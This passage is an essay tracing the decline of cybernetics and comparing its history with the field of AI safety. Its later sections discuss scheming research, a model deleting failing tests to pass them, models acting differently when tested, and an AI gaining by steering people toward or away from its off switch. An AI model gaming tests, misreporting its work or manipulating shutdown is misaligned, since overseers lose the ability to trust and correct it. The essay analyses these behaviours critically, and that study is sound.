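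The decline may have started before the book that people often blame for it. *Neurons Spike Back* (2018), a citation study that Haigh reports, found that work on neural networks was more prominent than symbolic AI through the 1950s and into the early 1960s. In the 1970s and 1980s, researchers cited it much less often than symbolic work. Citations don't show whether people left because the networks didn't work, because they couldn't get money or because colleagues discouraged them. Rosenblatt had also invited a backlash. After one demonstration, the *New York Times* reported that the Navy expected a perceptron to walk, talk, reproduce itself and be conscious.

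### Trouble among the cyberneticians

Cybernetics had weaknesses unrelated to AI. Around 1952, Wiener abruptly cut off contact with McCulloch and Pitts and wrote to the president of MIT accusing their group of misusing research funds, among other things. Wiener's biographers Flo Conway and Jim Siegelman, relying on Pitts's friend Jerome Lettvin, say that Wiener's wife had turned him against the group with an invented story. Others have explained the break differently. Pitts destroyed the long thesis he had been writing on three-dimensional neural networks.

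Conway and Siegelman think this break was a central reason cybernetics never fulfilled its potential. It may well have deprived the field of a better theory of neural networks, though nobody can now check how good the thesis was. But the break came before most of the fashion for cybernetics, so it can't have caused the later fall by itself. The field was also losing its founders. Von Neumann was dying of cancer in 1955, Wiener died in 1964 and Pitts in 1969.

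The American Society for Cybernetics was too weak to make up for this. It grew out of a luncheon club in Washington. When it incorporated on 6 August 1964, its first directors included John J. Ford of the CIA, Paul Henshaw of the Atomic Energy Commission and Douglas Knight of IBM, according to the society. The National Science Foundation helped it start a journal. In the early 1970s the officers quarrelled with the journal's publisher, went to arbitration and lost. A rival society then appeared in Philadelphia, and the original one held no meetings in the late 1970s. After the two reunited, the society usually had fewer than 400 members. In 1987 it decided to concentrate on second-order cybernetics, and membership fell to about 100.

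### Did AI researchers defund cybernetics?

Peter Cariani made a much harsher charge in 2010. He wrote that by the mid-1960s the proponents of symbolic AI had gained control of national funding and "ruthlessly defunded cybernetics research", in a passage that Rodemann and Bailie (2025) quote in *Generalization Bounds and Stopping Rules for Learning with Self-Selected Data*. If he is right, the damage should be visible at von Foerster's laboratory. Müller lists all 25 of its grants with their dates, which makes it possible to count how many were running at any time:

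| Date | Grants running |
|---|---|
| 1 June 1964 | 3 |
| 1 June 1966 | 5 |
| 1 June 1968 | 7 |
| 1 June 1970 | 3 |
| 1 June 1972 | 1 |

The list doesn't give the size of each grant, so total funding may have changed somewhat differently from the number of grants. Still, the laboratory had more than twice as many grants in 1968 as in 1964, and the Air Force paid for most of them. The collapse came around 1970, several years later than Cariani's date.

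Umpleby and Müller both blame the Mansfield Amendment, in which Congress limited military research money to work with a military purpose. Müller dates its effects from 1969–70, and Umpleby places it in the early 1970s. Haigh describes another law, from 1973, that applied specifically to ARPA, but it can't have ended the laboratory's Air Force grants, which had run out by then. The amendment's supporters wanted to calm campuses during the Vietnam War, but it cut off researchers whose work did not serve the war.

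In *The End of the Biological Computer Laboratory*, Müller adds that the Air Force dissolved the office that had paid for much of this research and forced out two sympathetic officials, Harold Wooster and Rowena Swanson. They told Ernst von Glasersfeld, who had a related project in Georgia, that he would get a larger contract, but on 6 January 1970 a telegram informed him that he had no money at all. That July, von Foerster wrote that he was in Washington nearly every second week, looking for a new sponsor while "old doors" were "being permanently walled up". By August 1972 he was paying his one remaining assistant himself.

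There is some evidence of hostility from AI researchers. In 1972 an anonymous reviewer who seemed to know MIT's AI projects well called one of von Foerster's proposals "so incredible that I hardly know how to describe my reaction". But reviewers from other fields objected too. One who studied the physiology of perception thought the proposed machines couldn't cope with even the known range of human perception, and another doubted that the project would be useful to society. By then most of the laboratory's money had already gone, which the letters that Müller prints blame on Washington, Richard Nixon and an increasingly corporate university.

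The charge that cybernetics was "ruthlessly defunded" by the mid-1960s looks wrong, although one laboratory can't settle the matter for the whole country. The charge is more plausible for neural networks in the 1970s. *The 30-Year Cycle In The AI Debate* (2018) says that advocates of symbolic AI had almost undisputed control of research funds, graduate programmes and journals. People with that much control can deprive a rival field of support without conspiring to, just by supporting the work they think is best.

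The restrictions on military funding also constrained AI research. *Man and Machine* (2013) says they pushed ARPA towards directed projects and away from the free exploration of the early years. AI researchers could rely on support from their departments, whereas von Foerster had to pay even for a secretary out of research grants. He decided to retire in 1974, and the laboratory had closed by 1976.

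### Where the parts went

Mead thought the trouble had started long before the money ran out. In 1968 she told the American Society for Cybernetics that its founders had hoped for a common language in which to do interdisciplinary research. "Instead, the whole thing fragmented," she said. Umpleby wonders whether it had ever come together. He identifies four traditions that went separate ways:

- The work of von Neumann and Alan Turing led to computer science, AI and robotics.
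- Wiener's work became part of electrical engineering.
- McCulloch's study of the brain and mind led to second-order cybernetics.
- Bateson and Mead's interests continued in social science and family therapy.

Kline also stresses that scientists in different disciplines and countries meant different things by cybernetics. If so, it is a little misleading to ask why cybernetics declined, because its parts had different fates and only the name had a single rise and fall.

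*The rise and fall of Cybernetics* (1984), by the librarian Mary Powers, traces the field's name through the Dewey decimal system. Cybernetics first appeared in 1958, in a note under information theory. In 1965 it had its own heading, with AI and information theory beneath it, and the 1979 edition named the whole group "Cybernetics and Related Disciplines". The revision Powers described in 1984 broke up the group. Computer science got its own number, AI became a special application of computers, and cybernetics became a subdivision of systems theory.

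Classifications lag behind research, so the 1979 peak doesn't mean cybernetics was thriving then. But the break-up is good evidence for absorption. Powers thought the people who met as cyberneticians in the 1940s had been inventing fields that didn't yet have names, and that these fields later grew so large that few people had time for the connections between them. She also blamed the cyberneticians, who in her view had stopped learning control theory. She said one could learn more about it from a 1984 textbook for car mechanics than Wiener or Ashby ever dreamed of.

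Powers noticed that no edition had ever linked cybernetics to the books on automatic control, which had their own number under engineering. This suggests that "absorption" is not quite the right word for control engineering. Engineers were already working on control when Wiener borrowed their ideas to describe living things, and they continued after the borrowing went out of fashion.

Other ideas moved to new fields. Family therapists and management consultants took up von Foerster's later work, and the German sociologist Niklas Luhmann used it in his theory of society. In the Soviet Union, Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, who founded much of the modern theory of machine learning, were students of the cybernetician Alexander Lerner. Rodemann and Bailie report that Vapnik and Chervonenkis's most famous paper appeared in the control section of the Academy of Sciences' proceedings after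 the statistics section declined it.

Absorption had a drawback, however, because ideas could be forgotten and then have to be reinvented. Umpleby complains that without university programmes in cybernetics, people keep reinventing its main ideas. His example is the Santa Fe Institute's work on complex systems, which rarely refers to cybernetics.

### The return of neural networks

Neural networks are the clearest case of an idea that AI researchers set aside and later needed. Haigh says that by the early 1980s the leading AI textbooks no longer mentioned them. A few small groups, including those of the psychologists David Rumelhart and James McClelland, kept working on them, and interest revived in the mid-1980s.

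Researchers lacked a way to train neural networks with several layers. Backpropagation works backwards from the error in a network's output, calculates how much each connection contributed to it, and adjusts all the connections to reduce the error. This is feedback in Wiener's sense, applied to the machine's own connections. Seppo Linnainmaa published a similar technique in 1970 without referring to neural networks. Paul Werbos developed one for neural networks at Harvard in the early 1970s but had trouble convincing his thesis committee. Rumelhart reinvented the method in 1986, and it became widely known. The idea might have spread a decade earlier if neural networks had been in favour, although the computers of the 1970s would have been too slow to do much with it.

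For years, neural network researchers called their work pattern recognition, machine learning or deep learning. They adopted the name "artificial intelligence" in the 2010s, when their networks began to beat expectations in one application after another, as Haigh recounts in *Artificial Intelligence Then and Now* (Communications of the ACM). McCarthy had chosen that name partly to get away from cybernetics, but people now use it mainly for systems descended from the neural networks of McCulloch and Pitts.

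This doesn't mean the cyberneticians were right all along. They had no backpropagation, very little data and, by today's standards, hardly any computing power. The success of neural networks also didn't bring back the rest of their programme, such as a general science of societies.

### Does the hype cycle fit?

Whether this history fits a hype cycle depends on what one plots. Use of the word "cybernetics" rose, peaked and fell, and has not recovered. Control engineering never had much of a trough. Neural networks first peaked around 1960, went through a long trough, partly recovered in the 1980s and then had a boom far larger than the first, unlike the gentle slope to a plateau that ends a hype cycle.

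Counting the success of neural networks as the recovery of cybernetics would make the model fit, but by that rule almost every large field recovers eventually, because almost all of them leave something useful behind. The model would then not have helped someone in 1970 decide whether to join von Foerster's laboratory.

AI's history doesn't follow the curve closely either. Many accounts describe an AI winter from 1974 to 1980, after the mathematician James Lighthill wrote a damning report for the British government's research council in 1973. Haigh checked this against the membership of SIGART, the AI interest group of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM). SIGART had 1,241 members in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969, and 3,500 by mid-1978. The ACM as a whole grew by less than 50% between 1969 and 1978. In Google's data on English-language books, mentions of AI also rose through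 the 1970s, while mentions of cybernetics fell sharply.

Haigh concludes that there was no broad winter in the 1970s. He thinks elite laboratories may have suffered, and their members wrote the memoirs. His membership figures are good evidence that interest was growing, but joining an interest group takes little effort, and membership doesn't measure how much research money was available. He accepts that a real winter began in the late 1980s, after a boom in expert systems, programs that applied rules taken from human specialists.

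In 1984 the AI researcher Drew McDermott had imagined such a collapse, in which the big projects failed, companies lost interest and "everybody hurriedly changes the names of their research projects to something else". Haigh says all of this had happened by 1989. As late as 2013, *Man and Machine* noted that many AI researchers deliberately used other names for their work, partly because those names helped them get funding.

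Like cybernetics, AI nearly lost its name while its methods survived under other labels. Haigh explains the different outcome by treating AI as a brand whose owners can change what they sell under it. From the 1970s to the 1990s the brand covered symbolic programs, and now it mostly covers neural networks. He thinks it came back because films and novels had made "artificial intelligence" familiar in a way that "machine learning" never was. That is hard to prove, especially since "cybernetics" was also associated with robots and science fiction. But if he is even partly right, whether a field's name survives is weak evidence of whether its original ideas worked.

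## What the precedent shows about AI safety

AI safety is a much younger field than AI, and its name could disappear too, whether or not its ideas are right. Few authors have compared it with cybernetics, and those few mostly compare ideas rather than histories. *The Varieties Of The Technological Control Problem* (2019) starts from Wiener's idea of control and surveys how people might control technology. Tuddenham says in *What Cybernetics Actually Is (And Why It Matters Now)* (2026) that almost everything people worry about in AI falls within questions cyberneticians have asked for decades. The argument that AI safety could fall the way cybernetics did has no prominent advocate, but the history supports a fairly strong version of it.

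### The cautionary case

AI safety, like cybernetics, puts several disciplines under one name. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden, Clarke and Whittlestone, 2023) describes a field that began as speculation and adopted the mathematics of decision theory in the 2000s. *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research* (Dean, Gilbert and colleagues, 2021) also lists psychology and economics among its origins. People in the field also disagree about basic questions. For *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), an interviewer asked 17 experts how human-level AI might go wrong, and found more opposition than expected to the standard view that the main threat is a takeover by misaligned AI.

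Mead complained that cybernetics had fragmented, and AI safety and AI ethics show signs of a similar split. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) studied 6,442 papers from 12 conferences. It associated AI safety with robustness and long-term risk, and AI ethics more with bias and present harms. About 83% of collaborations stayed within one of the two fields, and 5% of the papers accounted for more than 85% of the connections between them. If the few researchers who wrote those papers lost interest, the parts could return to computer security, philosophy and law, as the absorption explanation predicts.

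The 83% figure may overstate how deep the split is. Roytburg and Miller sorted authors by the keywords in their papers, and 51% of authors with at least two papers had used keywords from both camps. The study also left out preprints and forum posts, where much AI safety work appears.

The word "alignment" has the same problem that "feedback" had. Burden and colleagues call a system aligned if it behaves according to the values of a particular person, institution or group. By this definition, if a lender's AI system turns down poor applicants exactly as the managers want, it is aligned with the lender. The ethics researchers whom Roytburg and Miller describe would first ask whose interests the lender's goal serves, and might well call the system misaligned.

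Some alignment theorists have inherited a confusing use of the word "model" from cybernetics. In 1970 Roger Conant and Ashby published a theorem under the title "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". Roughly, they proved that the simplest of the best possible regulators always responds to the same conditions in the same way. For a thermostat that should keep a room at one temperature whatever the weather, a rule like "heat when it's cold, cool when it's hot" therefore counts as a "model" of the weather, though nobody could use it to predict the weather. *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* says Conant and Ashby's paper makes misleading claims. It also quotes the alignment researcher John Wentworth, who calls the title's claim "simply false" if "model" has its usual meaning. The paper is a small example of the overpromising explanation,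 since the theorem is true but the title claims much more than the theorem proves.

The displacement explanation is relevant to AI safety's institutions. Von Foerster's laboratory taught few students and depended on a few military offices, and it closed when they stopped paying. AI safety also grew up largely outside university departments. According to Celia Ford's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, published in Transformer in December 2025, modern alignment research grew from the work of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who in 2000 founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and until recently most academics thought it "very fringe". AI companies and non-profits now do much of the research. When the AI professor David Krueger asked researchers outside academia why they did not publish in the usual places, a common answer was "All the people I want to talk to are already working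 with me."

Much of the non-profits' money comes from donors connected with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources. The largest such donor that Ford discusses, Coefficient Giving, had given more than $205 million since January 2024, or roughly $107 million a year, to groups working on the arrival of very powerful AI. It is also the main funder of Transformer, so this criticism of the field's dependence was funded by the same source. A donor could change its priorities for reasons unrelated to the quality of the research, as Congress did when it restricted military grants.

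Researchers at AI companies face a different constraint, which is their employers' review of their papers. A former OpenAI employee told the publication Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff searched papers for unflattering implications, and that this affected which projects people were willing to start. This could bias what the whole field knows, because outsiders can't correct for unpublished results.

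Insularity can also make researchers too ready to believe one another. Transformer quotes a team who worry that research on "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues its own goals, may repeat the mistakes of ape-language research 50 years ago. Those researchers wanted to find language in apes and over-interpreted what they saw. In an Effective Altruism Forum discussion started by guneyulasturker, one commenter similarly argues that AI safety researchers assume capable AI systems will resemble animals. Cyberneticians emphasized similarities between animals and machines, and Shalizi objected that the mechanisms differ.

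### Where the likeness is weaker

AI safety has been much better than cybernetics at producing successors. Applications to MATS, a programme that pairs new researchers with mentors, rose about twentyfold in three years, according to Transformer. Readers who commented on Transformer's site thought Ford's criticism was a few years out of date. One said that most MATS scholars publish at a main conference, and that the UK AI Security Institute had offered £15 million in grants but could fund only half the projects it wanted to. Governments, companies, universities and charities now support the field, so losing one patron would probably hurt it less than losing the Air Force hurt von Foerster.

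In its best years, cybernetics had more publicity than some of its members wanted. AI safety, by contrast, had traditionally excluded the public "by design", according to Transformer's April 2026 article *The AI safety movement needs normies*. The article suggested that advocates give up some control of their message to reach people with more immediate worries about AI. This might win political support, but it would also bring AI safety closer to the situation Shannon warned about, in which people who like the field's vocabulary greatly outnumber those who can check its results.

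### Testing real systems

AI safety researchers can experiment on the systems they worry about, which is the best reply to the cautionary case. They can give a model the same task a thousand times, change one sentence in the instructions and compare what it does. Cyberneticians who compared a society to a feedback machine could not rerun the society under different conditions.

Some organisations exist mainly to do this. METR, for example, is a non-profit formed to evaluate the most advanced AI models, according to Transformer.

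Researchers can test AI safety methods on real systems, which makes the field look more like information theory, whose narrow core gave telephone engineers results they needed. Customers want models that do only what they have authorised, so companies would have a reason to keep funding some alignment research even if every charitable donor withdrew. But companies might not fund work on rarer and more remote dangers. AI safety could then end as cybernetics did, with engineers absorbing the useful methods and nobody responsible for the larger question.

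A failed test is also much easier to interpret than a passed one. A model with a true failure rate of 0.3% would have about a 5% chance of passing all of 1,000 tests, because 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.05, but it would fail about 3,000 times in a million uses. Even this calculation assumes that the tests resemble real use and that the model doesn't behave differently when it recognises a test.

Wiener had a similar difficulty when data from one pilot did little to help him predict the next pilot's behaviour. A good score can also replace the question it was meant to answer. Roytburg and Miller say that AI safety researchers often treat alignment as something to verify with benchmarks and red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Critics call this "safetywashing" because the scores replace a judgement about what the system ought to do.

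Another approach, mechanistic interpretability, is to work out how the parts of a neural network produce its answers. This might reveal a danger that no test had triggered, but experts disagree about how much to expect from it. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has called the surge of interest "misguided", and the publication Transformer reported in late 2025 that Google DeepMind was pulling back from some of its work in the area. One company's change of priorities is a reason not to count on the approach yet, though it doesn't show that the approach has failed.

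Cyberneticians promised powers they did not have, and mostly disappointed people. If AI safety researchers promised more assurance than they could provide, a company might rely on it and release a dangerous model. Companies may also find good news easier to publish. A former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that the company had "a much, much lower bar" for claims about how good AI will be than for talk of its downsides.

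### Wiener's warning and Samuel's reply

If AI safety lost its funding and its name, people might stop repeating its warnings without ever having refuted them. This happened to some extent with cybernetics. The Air Force would have ended von Foerster's grants whether or not Wiener was right about dangerous machines, so their end is not evidence for or against his warnings.

Wiener had been giving his warning for years. According to Freethink's *AI doomerism isn't new. Meet the original alarmist*, he wrote in a 1949 essay for the *New York Times* that machines would do what people asked, not what they ought to have asked. The newspaper rejected two drafts. The best-known version of the warning is *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960), published in *Science*. Wiener wrote there that when people can't interfere with a machine once it has started, they need to make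 certain beforehand that its purpose is "the purpose which we really desire".

Wiener's example was a machine that learns to fight a war by playing war games. Suppose it gains one point for each enemy base it destroys and loses one for each of its own bases destroyed. Plan A destroys 40 enemy bases and loses 10, for 30 points. Plan B destroys 90 and loses 20, for 70 points, but every city in the country burns. Burned cities don't affect the score, so the machine chooses plan B, which Wiener would have called a "nominal victory on points".

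The thermostat with k = 2.5 had the right goal but failed because it reacted too strongly. The war machine does its job perfectly, but its goal is wrong. Feedback doesn't help because the machine measures only points. A more capable machine could even be worse, since a weak one might never find plan B.

Wiener's warning was also about speed. Hong (2004), in *Man and Machine in the 1960s*, summarises him as saying that people "may not know, until too late, when to turn it off". This was becoming a practical problem, as American manufacturers had seven general-purpose digital machines in 1951 and about 7,500 ten years later.

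AI safety researchers have since stated the problem of turning a machine off more precisely. Suppose a machine maximises its average score, and finishing a task would earn it 10 points on average. If shutdown is worth 2 points, the machine gains by keeping people away from the off switch, and if shutdown is worth 20, it gains by provoking them into pressing it. Even if shutdown is worth exactly 10, the machine can gain by gambling. A plan with equal chances of scoring 20 or 0 averages only 10, but if the machine can get people to shut it down whenever the plan goes badly, it scores either 20 or 10, for an average of 15.

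Burden and colleagues attribute the general result to Nate Soares and colleagues, and say that none of the options is satisfactory. They add that people don't obviously maximise anything, and that it is unclear whether very capable AI systems will. The result is an advance on Wiener, who had the worry but no such result, though it strictly applies only to machines that maximise something.

Arthur Samuel of IBM, who had written the checkers program, replied to Wiener in *Science* on 16 September 1960. He wrote that a machine has no will and that, apart from rare malfunctions, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". He allowed that a machine may seem to have intentions, but said these are the programmer's own, or subsidiary ones that the machine derives from them by rules the programmer specified (quoted in *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*, Today in Science History). Samuel doesn't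 seem to have changed his mind by 1981, when he called an earlier, calmer paper of Wiener's "level-headed" in *The Future of Automatic Machinery* and contrasted it with Wiener's 1960 article.

Samuel's reply is an argument against the idea that machines will develop a will of their own and rebel. It doesn't answer Wiener's war game example, because the machine in it needs no will. Its output follows from what people put into it, including scoring rules that left out the cities. The two men's real disagreement was over whether programmers can foresee the consequences of what they put in. Samuel's own program makes his side harder to defend, since he wrote the procedure by which it learned but did not choose each of its moves.

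A made-up example shows how each view applies to a present-day AI model. Suppose a company asks a model to repair a program until it passes all its tests. The model deletes the tests that fail, but when someone asks it separately, it says that deleting tests is cheating. AI safety researchers call this kind of behaviour reward hacking, one of the five problems in a research agenda that Roytburg and Miller describe.

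Samuel could say that people put much of this behaviour into the model, since they set the goal and let it edit the tests. But no programmer wrote a rule for deleting the tests. The model's behaviour came from training, and its makers could not find it by reading a list of instructions. Samuel's phrase "rules specified by the programmer" describes the programs of 1960 much better than a large neural network.

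The example fits Wiener's warning better, because the model does what the company asked for and not what the company wanted. But the war machine destroys the cities because nothing in its rules mentions them, whereas this model can describe what is wrong with deleting the tests. If a model can describe the right purpose correctly and still act against it, writing that purpose down may not be enough.

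An invented example can't show that the catastrophes Wiener feared are likely. Freethink counts him among the prophets whose predictions did not come true, and some of them, including mass unemployment, haven't. But his main warning was about what happens if people give a fast and powerful machine the wrong purpose, and for decades almost nobody had a machine powerful enough to test it. *Norbert Wiener's paper Some Moral and Technical Consequences*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that Wiener's article overlaps strongly with later discussions of AI risk. Those discussions might have had a better start if cybernetics had kept more of its readers.

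### Attempts to revive cybernetics

Some people now want to revive cybernetics as a field. The Foundation for American Innovation's *It's Cybernetics All The Way Down* (2026) says that the field receded but its ideas did not. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (2026) goes further and proposes an "Agent Cybernetics" for AI systems that carry out long tasks. It warns of goal drift, in which a system gradually loses track of its goal during a long task and so becomes misaligned even if it started with the right values. To prevent this, it proposes an outer feedback loop that keeps restoring the goal.

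The paper also treats a common training method as two regulators, one above the other. A reward model, trained on people's judgements, scores the main model's answers, and the main model learns to get higher scores. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* argues that effort spent improving the reward model would help alignment more than equal effort spent enlarging the main model. Researchers could test this by trying both, whereas most of the old comparisons between markets and organisms could not be tested. Without such a test, "second-order regulation" is mainly a new name for something engineers already do.

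The largest institutional revival is the School of Cybernetics at the Australian National University (ANU) in Canberra, which officially launched on 29 November 2022, according to OpenGov Asia. Its founder, Genevieve Bell, came from the chip company Intel and hoped to bring systems thinking into government policy, as Brandon How reported in *Cybernetics and the future of policy*. In *The new cybernetics*, the school prefers the term "cyber-physical systems" to AI, meaning systems that sense their surroundings and act on them, such as drones and self-driving vehicles. It studies these systems together with the people and environments around them.

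In *Inside ANU's School of Cybernetics*, the student newspaper Woroni reported that the school had 28 academic staff, only 15 PhD students and one master's programme, and questioned how much research it produced. A whistleblower said that 91% of the school's grades between 2019 and 2024 were high distinctions. The university replied that small groups of students often get higher grades, and asked Woroni to retract the article. In January 2026 Woroni kept the article but apologised for not putting the staffing and scholarship figures in context, and added that the school, like many others, had taken substantial budget cuts.

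The ANU School of Cybernetics is still open, and the ANU College of Systems & Society's *Our Schools and Centres* lists it beside engineering and computing. The college was called the College of Engineering, Computing and Cybernetics until the university dropped all three subjects from the name in a reorganisation proposed in ANU's *VC's staff update*.
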